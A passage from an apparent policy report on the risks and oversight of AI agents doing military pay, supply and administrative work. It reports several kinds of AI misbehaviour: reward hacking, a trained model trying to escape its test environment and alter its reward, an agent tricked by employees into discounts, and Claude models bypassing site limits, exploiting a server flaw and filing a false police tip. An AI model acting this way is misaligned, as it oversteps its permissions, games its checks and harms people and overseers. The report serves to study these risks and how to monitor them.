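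Suppose a pay help desk receives 1,000 requests a week (the figures here are invented). Clerks used to close 700 of them, and soldiers reopened 5 per cent of those, or 35. With an AI agent, the desk closes 950 and soldiers reopen 30 per cent, or 285. The desk solves 665 requests a week either way, but the number it closes has risen by 36 per cent.

The first things to check are therefore reopened requests and calls to other offices about the same problem. A manager may miss a failure that the unpaid soldier notices at once, particularly if the software counts a reopened request as a new one. Some soldiers also give up, so even an accurate count of reopened requests understates the problem. The desk can reduce the damage by letting the soldier close the request, or by ringing a sample of soldiers a week later to ask whether the money arrived.

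Use of AI can become a target of this kind. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed US official describes an order to staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted to force people to learn a new skill, which is reasonable. But an employee can comply by pasting a finished report into a chatbot and ignoring the reply. This would still add to the usage figures, which partly determine future funding under Hegseth's memorandum.

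Models can also learn this habit in training. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its result passes an automatic check. In "reward hacking", which is specification gaming during training, the model passes the check without doing the task. ITmedia reports that in April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10 per cent of the task environments then in use had a problem such as reward hacking, a broken task or a wrong configuration.

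Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of the real environments in which reward hacking was possible, to see what effect this had. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape from its test environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved comparably. Because the experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, it is evidence that the mechanism exists but gives little indication of how strong it is in a product on sale.

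A supply office can't inspect how a vendor trained its agent, but it can test the agent with a few tasks that are impossible to complete, such as an order for a part number that doesn't exist. A good agent reports that it failed. If the agent orders the nearest match and marks the job complete, it should not be placing orders alone.

### The same flaw in fifty units

Fifty clerks in fifty supply offices mostly make their mistakes on different days, but one bad update to a shared model can affect every office on the same day. The table uses invented figures to compare two extreme cases. In both, each office has a 2 per cent chance of a badly wrong set of orders on any given day.

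| | Errors independent | Error shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of offices in error per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no office in error | 36% | 98% |
| Days with five or more offices in error | 0.3% | 2% |
| Days with all 50 offices in error | Practically never | 2% |

The averages are identical. When errors are independent, an office that runs out of hoses can nearly always borrow from a neighbour, but when the error is shared, no neighbour has any on about seven days a year. An inspector who visits on an ordinary day will probably prefer the shared system, because it has no shortages on 98 days in 100. Real offices fall somewhere between the columns, because even those that share a model use it on different local data.

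A flaw that affects every order at once is easy to spot because fifty offices will complain within hours. Flaws that affect only unusual cases are harder to spot. If each office sees one refusal a month like that of the sergeant with two spellings of her surname, each of the fifty clerks corrects what looks like an isolated error. Only someone who receives error reports from all the offices can see the pattern, and only if the clerks report cases they have already fixed.

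Australia's "Robodebt" scheme went wrong in this way, although it used a simple formula and no AI. From 2015 the government looked for people it had overpaid in welfare. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was out of work for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had correctly reported nothing. The scheme raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

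The people who received the letters noticed the error first, and then their lawyers did. In 2017 a tribunal member decided in one case that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and it kept using averaging against other people until 2019.

The best protection is to release a new version of the AI to three or four offices first and compare them with the rest for two weeks. The offices also need a searchable log and a way to go back to the previous version. Buying from several vendors also helps, but probably less than it seems to, because vendors train their models on much of the same text.

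### Errors passed from one agent to the next

Suppose a mechanic writes, "Hose looks a bit worn, check at next service." One agent summarises the note as "hose worn". A second orders a replacement. A third sees an open order for a part and lists the truck as out of service, and a fourth takes the truck off next week's convoy. Each agent acted sensibly on what it received, but the first summary left out the mechanic's doubt, and the other agents had no reason to look for it.

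Small error rates also add up along a chain of agents. If four agents are each right 99 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nothing later corrects them, the chain is right about 96 per cent of the time. With ten agents, the figure is about 90 per cent. An office that tests each agent separately will get good results for all ten and can miss the chain's higher error rate.

The first visible sign is usually two records that can't both be true, such as a fuel receipt for a truck that the readiness report lists as broken. The driver will notice, and so might a clerk who handles both records. People who see only the last agent's output are unlikely to notice, because a false entry there looks the same as a true one.

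Michigan's unemployment office ran a chain of this kind between 2013 and 2015. Its software, MiDAS, looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't reply, the software could treat that as grounds for a finding of fraud, and the state could then take wages and tax refunds. Many people learned of the accusation only after the money had gone. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the software had made without human involvement, 93 per cent were wrong. The mechanism would be the same if a personnel agent messaged a soldier on exercise, received no reply and passed "no response" to an agent that stops allowances.

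Three safeguards would have helped in Michigan and would also help in a supply office. Each agent can pass on the original note with its summary, so that a later agent or a person can check the summary against it. A missing reply should stay recorded as missing and never be treated as an answer. A person should also check the decision just before the step that is hardest to undo, which is removing the truck from the convoy in one case and stopping the soldier's money in the other.

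### Tampering with supply or personnel data

An enemy may be able to disrupt supply by altering the records the AI relies on, without attacking the AI itself. Spare parts could then go to the wrong depot, or a qualified soldier could appear unqualified. Small changes are the most dangerous because they look like ordinary mistakes, and staff will correct them one at a time without asking who made them.

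The best clue that someone has tampered with stock records may be that the errors are all in the same direction. Typing errors make some figures too high and others too low, whereas hostile changes tend to help somebody. If every error in the past month has left the same brigade short, an officer should ask why. A person who counts the shelves would see the shortage first, while security staff might see an account changing records at odd hours. They need to talk to each other because each has only part of the evidence.

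People can also mislead an agent by writing to it. Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had an AI agent called Claudius run the vending machines in Anthropic's offices, where it took requests, negotiated prices and ordered stock. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that Claudius lost "quite a bit of money" because employees kept tricking it. One employee got $200 out of it by saying that it had earlier promised a discount. People reviewed the agent's purchase requests, but this loss came from the price it charged, which they did not review.

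The developers responded by adding a second AI, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, to settle prices with the first. This may help against a single persuasive customer, but less so if both agents rely on the same false record. An unusual order should therefore depend on a second source that the requester can't change. That would be the sales log for a claimed discount, and it could be a phone call to the workshop for a sudden request for 400 hoses.

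Offices can contain an attack by restricting who may change records, keeping copies from earlier dates and setting a spending limit for each unit. The copies need to go back further than the likely date of the tampering, because an office that keeps only last week's version may restore the enemy's changes.

### What harmless records reveal together

An AI system can also cause harm when its records and its answer are correct, as in Garrett Lee's example of a routine maintenance question that exposes weak units. Suppose a transport company has 20 trucks. The maintenance log shows that six are waiting for parts, and the supply system gives a delivery time of 45 days. The personnel system lists 14 qualified drivers, and the leave calendar shows that five of them will be away next month. None of these records is very sensitive alone, but together they show that the company will have only nine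 drivers for its 14 working trucks, so it can send out fewer than half its trucks next month. That information would be useful to an enemy, and more useful if it covered every company in the division.

People could always have worked this out, but it took an afternoon and access to four systems. An AI system connected to all four removes that obstacle. Under the US executive order on classified information, a compilation of unclassified items can already be classified if together they reveal something that the separate items do not. But someone has to notice that a compilation exists, and it is easy to miss when it appears as an answer in a chat window.

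A similar exposure happened without AI. In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' running and cycling routes. Each route was an ordinary record of somebody's exercise, but in places such as Syria and Afghanistan, where few local people used the app, the combined routes traced the outlines of military bases and the paths soldiers took around them. Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed this out in January 2018.

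There may be no early sign of the problem, because nothing breaks and the user is satisfied. A security officer who reads what people have asked the system, as well as which files they opened, is best placed to notice it. Before launch, the same officer could spend a day asking the system the questions an enemy would ask.

An agent should also have no more access than the person using it. If a clerk may not open the personnel system, the agent should not use it to answer the clerk's questions. This won't stop a user who has legitimate access to all four systems, so the military may have to ban some questions, such as how many vehicles a unit can move, or allow them only on a more secure network. These restrictions would hinder legitimate work, since a maintenance officer who asks about next month's drivers usually needs the answer.

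### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. All the cases came from the company's own evaluations and internal use. None was a military deployment, but the work resembled the routine tasks of an administrative agent, such as filling in forms, looking things up and dealing with web pages that don't load.

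Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish a task. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task.

A research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run its calculations there. Another model took an access token that a state agency's dashboard gives to every visitor and used it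 to obtain public data that the agency normally charges for.

PJ Media, a partisan outlet, reported in *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) that a State Department official had confirmed that a test model also submitted 20 visa applications. The department processed none of them.

The case that drew the most attention involved the police. On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in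 unsolved Philly murder*. A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps like this, so a list of permitted actions would have been safer for a test that did not need to send anything.

Anthropic took months to find some of the incidents, even though it had transcripts of what its models did. The table gives the approximate delays, including two from the more serious security tests that Anthropic disclosed earlier in the year.

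| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained internet access in a security test | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
| Earliest of three incidents in the first security review | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | About three months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

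Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The delays had several causes. Anthropic did not start reviewing the older transcripts until 23 July. It then used an AI agent to search them quickly, and the search missed a whole set. Anthropic said in September that it had found that set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. The company also looked for serious incidents first and mild ones, such as stray forms, later, so it got to the police tip later.

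The widened search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, which would take a person about 15 years to read at one per second. Software therefore has to filter them before people read any, and in this search the first stage checked for signs of internet access. An office that runs a vendor's agent will have fewer transcripts, but it will probably be less skilled at searching them and may not own the logs.

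Nobody on the receiving end reported the problem either. The Philadelphia website marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it or had reason to complain. A good filter on the receiving end can therefore hide a faulty agent from its owner. If a supplier's software discards an army agent's malformed orders without notifying anyone, the army may not find out until it runs out of supplies.

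Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, introduced in August, that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. When the company tested its newer measures against the October cases, they stopped every one. This is encouraging, but the company already knew about those cases, and future failures may differ from them.

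On the day of the report, Trump administration officials said AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*. This requirement could shorten the nine days it took to tell the police, but not the 72 days before anyone at the company knew.

Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, and the known facts support this. The report does not establish how often agents misbehave, whether they use Claude or another model. Other companies have had similar trouble. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* reports that OpenAI apologised in September after one of its agents exploited an Australian health data portal.

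### Losing the supplier

The military can lose access to an AI agent that works perfectly because of a dispute unrelated to the agent's task. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

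The effects on routine work appeared quickly. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from two weeks later, quotes an official who said that staff were in some cases searching large datasets by hand in Excel, a job they had previously given to Claude. Programmers were losing Claude Code, a tool for writing software, and developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift data, because these would not carry over to another company's model. Some staff delayed switching because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The sources were anonymous and many of them liked Claude, so they may have dwelt on the losses.

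A memo that month allowed exemptions only for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. An office that used Claude for leave forms or spare parts could not qualify. Routine work can often tolerate an interruption of a few days, but a pay office that has moved its clerks elsewhere can't go without its AI agent for six months.

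The replacement went faster than some had feared. One contractor's chief executive had told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. He said users of the Maven system liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. In October a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). There seems to be no public count of how many of the small, home-made agents staff rebuilt, abandoned or replaced with manual work. The Pentagon also hasn't published error rates from before and after the switch, which an office would need to know whether its new agent makes more mistakes.

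The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply risk under two statutes, and the courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, permanently blocked one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is still in force. It allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

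Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The full court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case.

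The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Washington court applied this to Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, and held that the company's motive did not matter. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, also in National Law Review, adds that the government might use the same power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so an office that builds on any of these models should plan for the possibility of having to stop using it.

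Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". A second AI supplier helps a supply office only if the office has already tested that supplier's model on its own orders. The office should also keep its instructions, test cases and records in a form that another company's agent can use. The warning sign of dependence is that nobody can say how the work would get done tomorrow without the agent. An office can test for this by switching the agent off for a day each quarter and seeing which jobs stop.

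Armed forces outside the United States also risk losing a model because another government cuts off their access. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from Anthropic's newest models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. *Anthropic in talks with Trump administration to reverse AI model restrictions* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that three days later the company was negotiating to have the order reversed. Fable 5 had been on the market for less than a week, so probably few foreign offices depended on it yet. A similar order would do far more damage if an allied army had used the model for two years to manage its spare parts.

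## How watchdogs and legislatures check the delegation

If an AI agent wrongly refuses a soldier's housing allowance, the soldier can complain about that one case, but an outside inspector can find out how many other soldiers the agent refused and who let it decide. In the United States, the main inspectors are the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the Pentagon for Congress, and the Pentagon's own Inspector General. Both have examined how the department manages AI, but neither appears to have published a review of whether an AI agent's clerical decisions were right.

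### What an inspector needs

To check the allowance agent, an auditor would need to see an inventory that lists it, a log of its decisions and the documents it read, the error rates of both the agent and the clerks, and the name of the official who allowed it to refuse claims. The log would let her ask experienced clerks to decide a sample of the refused claims afresh. Without it, she could do little more than interview the staff.

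Most federal agencies have to keep and publish an inventory of the AI they use. The Pentagon does not have to, though it is taking some steps to track its AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in February 2026 CDAO officials counted 378 "use cases", meaning specific scenarios in which the department uses AI. The officials thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

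Pentagon staff had built more than 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil by mid-April, so either some use cases cover thousands of agents or most agents are missing from the count of use cases. An auditor sampling from such a list would probably never find an allowance agent that a staff sergeant built in two afternoons. GAO publishes a table of its own AI uses, so such a list is practical, at least for a small agency with few secrets.

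The Pentagon has published almost nothing about logs or error rates for its clerical systems, and it may not always have a right to the vendor's records. GAO found in April that the department did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, including which contract terms on data rights and testing had worked well, because its policies did not require it to. If one office signed a contract that gave it no access to an agent's logs, another could therefore agree to the same terms a year later.

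Responsibility is clearer, but only at a high level. CDAO officials told GAO that the Pentagon's components (the services, agencies and commands) had designated or hired people to lead their work on responsible AI. The Army's lead can explain its policy but is unlikely to know why one agent rejected a marriage certificate. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon said the department had plenty of senior officials but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reported.

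GAO has a strong legal right to the Pentagon's records, which the Pentagon must provide within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, the head of GAO can write to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to respond. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025), GAO carried out 741 reviews of the Pentagon between October 2021 and August 2024 and identified only five with significant delays. The Inspector General examined three of these, on nuclear forces, the law of war and new Army and Marine Corps units. The Pentagon took between 10 and 23 months to hand over the most sensitive material, and GAO never sent the formal letter.

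An audit of hose orders should be among the easy cases. But Pentagon rules also require extra coordination before staff release records that contain personal information, as pay files do, or that belong to an outside body, which might include a vendor's logs. A ten-month delay would do more harm to an audit of AI than to most others, because the vendor might have replaced the model by then.

### GAO's review of October 2026

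GAO published its latest review of responsible AI in the Pentagon on 14 October 2026. A Senate committee had asked for it in a report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025, and the work took just over two years. The auditors surveyed ten components about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works on weapons of mass destruction.

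| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Requirements that match the responsible AI tenets | Four said the project had none |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
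| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Sharing resources and good practice with other components | Six said it would help them apply the tenets |

The four answers about requirements are hard to interpret. KJZZ described the requirements as not "aligned" with the tenets, while EconoTimes reported that no requirements matched them. Either description could mean that a project conflicts with the tenets, or only that its engineers didn't consider the tenets when they wrote the requirements. Czyz, the review's director, said that some of the projects were at an early stage.

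The answers about monitoring are more worrying. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems. Someone may turn out to have that job, but people who help build a system without knowing whether it will be monitored are unlikely to have planned the logs a monitor would need. The four components that had identified no risks might have very safe projects, or they might not have looked hard enough.

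The survey contains little direct information about clerical agents. Its projects tended to be for battlefield use, such as software that recognises targets, processes surveillance or improves tactical decisions. At least one project involved agentic AI, but the published accounts do not connect it to office work. The ten components did not include the Defense Logistics Agency or the agency that pays the troops. GAO warned that findings from the sample cannot be generalised to the rest of the department.

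The answers are also old. GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, several months before GenAI.mil opened, although it updated its project descriptions until March 2026. Even perfect answers from all ten components would not cover the agents that clerks and sergeants began building in spring 2026.

Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force found its suppliers' proprietary models opaque about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. That complaint from the survey probably does apply to offices that use commercial AI. A pay office that rents a model, for example, could struggle to find out why the model refuses certain surnames. The Marine Corps said the tools for applying the tenets were not available on classified networks.

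### A council without a charter and an office without staff

The Responsible AI Working Council, a forum where staff from across the Pentagon can sort out such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI and government-wide work on managing AI risks. In the meantime, four components ran into difficulties that they thought the council could have eased. Air Force officials, for example, struggled to find out what other components were doing as the Air Force built its own oversight system.

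The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it must meet. If one service found that an agent was rejecting valid claims, the council would be a natural place to warn the others. A faulty update could do a lot of damage if the council again went as long without meeting.

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which organises the council, is authorised to have ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. The components handle most of the oversight of the 378 known use cases, so the number of central posts is only a rough measure of oversight. But GAO found that the staff shortage had held back further steps the CDAO wanted to take. In April 2026, the Pentagon had still not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

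GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations in an email. KJZZ reported that it had carried out neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short to prove much. CDAO officials had already given the auditors a better reason for doubt when they said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was restructuring. The Pentagon could also decide that the division needs fewer people and claim that this meets the staffing recommendation.

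GAO can't compel the Pentagon to carry out the recommendations it has accepted. In July 2026 the department had 1,567 open GAO recommendations, including 53 priority ones, according to Legis1. It had implemented 17 of the 79 priority recommendations on the previous year's list. GAO has therefore suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations on AI, ExecutiveGov reports. One would require it to specify which organisations handle which parts of the work, and the other would assign responsibility and set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify that workforce. A department that can't do this will also struggle to tell whether it has enough people to check its AI agents.

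Some recommendations lead to changes. In March 2024, in line with advice from GAO, the CDAO set out a process for reviewing each year whether its AI strategy needed an update. Setting this up cost little and required no new staff.

### The CDAO's demotion

The Inspector General had found similar confusion two years earlier. The deputy secretary of defence had wanted the directive on the CDAO's responsibilities by 1 June 2022, but it was still in draft two years later. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) attributes the delay to the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. Officials inside and outside the CDAO said the lack of policy had left people unsure what the office was responsible for.

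Those findings are now mostly out of date. The CDAO finished an overdue plan for its AI strategy before the Inspector General published the final report, and in October 2026 GAO cited the directive as a source of the CDAO's authority. The Inspector General had also intended to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI, but set that aside to concentrate on the missing policies. An evaluation of the products would have been more useful to someone who wants to know whether an agent works.

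On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Chief Digital and AI Officer report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". In his memo, Feinberg presented the move as a way to link research with use in the field, simplify management and deliver AI faster.

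Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the CDAO's predecessor, said the move signalled to the force that AI was not a priority. GenAI.mil's rapid spread since then could be cited against his view. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command, said in May 2026 that the move had helped the office work "much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). But a precedent supports Shanahan. Senior officials reportedly thought that the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, had lost influence when it reported to the same under secretary, and Congress later made its director report directly to the secretary of defence.

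This argument is mostly about speed and status. For oversight, it matters more that the staff who are meant to question an agent now work for the research chief, Emil Michael, who is one of GenAI.mil's main promoters. But the old arrangement had a similar conflict, because the CDAO has always had the job of spreading AI, and its responsible AI staff were supposed to speed up adoption by making systems trustworthy. The council also stopped meeting while the CDAO still reported to the deputy secretary, so the CDAO's higher place in the hierarchy did not protect the council.

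### Cuts at the operational test office

The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, oversees tests of whether weapon systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within a week, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing has since partly recovered.

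The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. At the staffing level Hegseth ordered, each civilian would have had nearly six programmes, even if no civilians did administrative work. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff report that they have more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they don't know well, and that this makes weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The changes streamlined some processes, but an interruption to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

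Besides weapons, the office has assessed business software, including GCSS-Army, the system Army units use to order parts. It has expertise that an audit of delegated decisions would need, such as how to design a fair test and judge whether a sample is large enough. With fewer specialists, it will probably concentrate on missiles and aircraft. A supply agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day could then go without an independent test because no single decision looks important enough.

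### Reports to Congress that AI drafts

Much of what Congress knows about the Pentagon comes from reports that the department writes about itself. Lawmakers demand hundreds of these a year, and the offices that write them have other duties. At an event in Washington on 12 June 2026, Michael gave one yearly report as an example of what GenAI.mil can do. He said that staff could load the relevant papers and have AI draft the report in five hours instead of 200, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026).

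Research official Jacob Glassman's team called its AI-drafted report its best in five years, but the team was judging its own work. It is unclear whether the committee that received the report agreed, or knew that AI had drafted it.

In their published remarks, neither official explained how staff checked the drafts. A thorough check might not fit into five hours. If a report contained 200 factual statements and a reviewer needed two minutes to compare each with its source, the check alone would take six hours and 40 minutes. Michael's figure may cover only the drafting, in which case the real saving is still large but smaller than he suggested. GAO's own rules are stricter in principle, since they require a person to review any AI-generated content that informs an audit before staff use it, and they require that content to rest on verifiable sources.

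A report could mislead Congress even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a committee asks how well the AI agent that handles Army allowance claims is working. An official writing the answer herself might call three pay offices and learn from a clerk that the agent keeps wrongly refusing people whose surnames have two spellings. An AI drafting the answer from monthly statistics would miss the problem. Each wrongful refusal could appear in those statistics as a claim closed in four minutes, which would make the agent look better.

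The risk grows if the office uses the same model for every step. A model that fails to connect two spellings of a name when it reads claims may also fail to connect the complaints when it summarises them, and so leave the problem out of the report. Congressional staff who use AI to shorten the report would remove more detail. There might then be nobody who has read both the soldiers' complaints and the account that Congress received.

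The case for AI drafting is still reasonable. Without it, an overstretched office may send its report a year late or not at all. People write poor reports too. A tired official facing 200 hours of work may copy last year's text and change the dates. If AI saves most of that time, the office could spend some of it calling the pay offices.

Congress could ask for reports that include the underlying figures, the name of the person who checked the report and the number of mistakes that person found in the draft. For routine decisions, lawmakers might learn more from one page of error rates and a random sample of cases, with names removed, than from 40 pages of prose. Committee staff could then check a few of the cases themselves.

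### What Congress requires

Congress requires more reporting on autonomous weapons than on AI used for office work. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must notify lawmakers within 30 days of any change to its directive on autonomous weapons. The following year's act requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon appears to have no similar duty to tell Congress when an AI agent gains the power to refuse a claim or place an order without approval.

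The 2026 act created a team to assess AI models and a steering committee to consider human oversight. Both might eventually help oversee routine decisions, but they are inside the Pentagon, so Congress would still depend on the department's account of its own work. The draft House bill for the next fiscal year would update policy on AI-enabled systems in general, but the final text would need to be more specific to help an auditor. It could require each component to list the types of decision that AI makes without approval (a much shorter list than one of 100,000 agents), name an official for each type, and keep the logs for a few years.

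In a letter on 21 September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed "growing concern" that agencies had put rapid adoption of AI ahead of effective governance, Military Times reported. Such a letter can prompt officials to explain themselves, but it doesn't oblige them to release an AI agent's records.

Secrecy limits what the public can learn from hearings. According to a U.S. Senate hearing record, senators heard from Cyber Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the CDAO in closed session before a public discussion of AI in cybersecurity. A closed session is understandable when officials are discussing how they defend networks, but there is much less reason to hold one on how often an AI agent gets housing allowances wrong.

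Audits that Congress orders can be open and detailed, but they are slow. While GAO was working on its October review, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil and switched AI suppliers. GAO reported faster on the test office, about 13 months after Hegseth ordered the cuts. An audit of one allowance agent could be faster still if the office had kept the logs.

### Scrutiny in the British Parliament

Britain's Parliament has also examined AI in weapons more closely than clerical AI. A House of Lords committee published a long report on AI in weapon systems in December 2023, and the House of Commons Defence Committee published one in January 2025 on developing AI skills and capacity in defence. Ministers normally reply to such reports within two months. They can reject the recommendations but must give their reasons publicly.

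The Commons Public Accounts Committee examined AI across the government in March 2025. Departments are supposed to publish records of the algorithms they use in decisions that affect the public, with exemptions that include national security. The committee found that they had published only 33 by January 2025. British lawmakers therefore have much the same trouble with AI inventories as American ones, even though the British rule is stricter on paper.

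American committees can order an audit, while Britain's National Audit Office decides for itself what to examine, after considering the Public Accounts Committee's suggestions. Like GAO, it has a legal right to see government documents. The yearly statements that the Ministry of Defence's senior AI officers submit would be a good place to start. The ministry does not appear to have to publish them or send them to Parliament, but a parliamentary committee could ask for the one from Defence Business Services and check whether its evidence includes the number of pay decisions that software got wrong.
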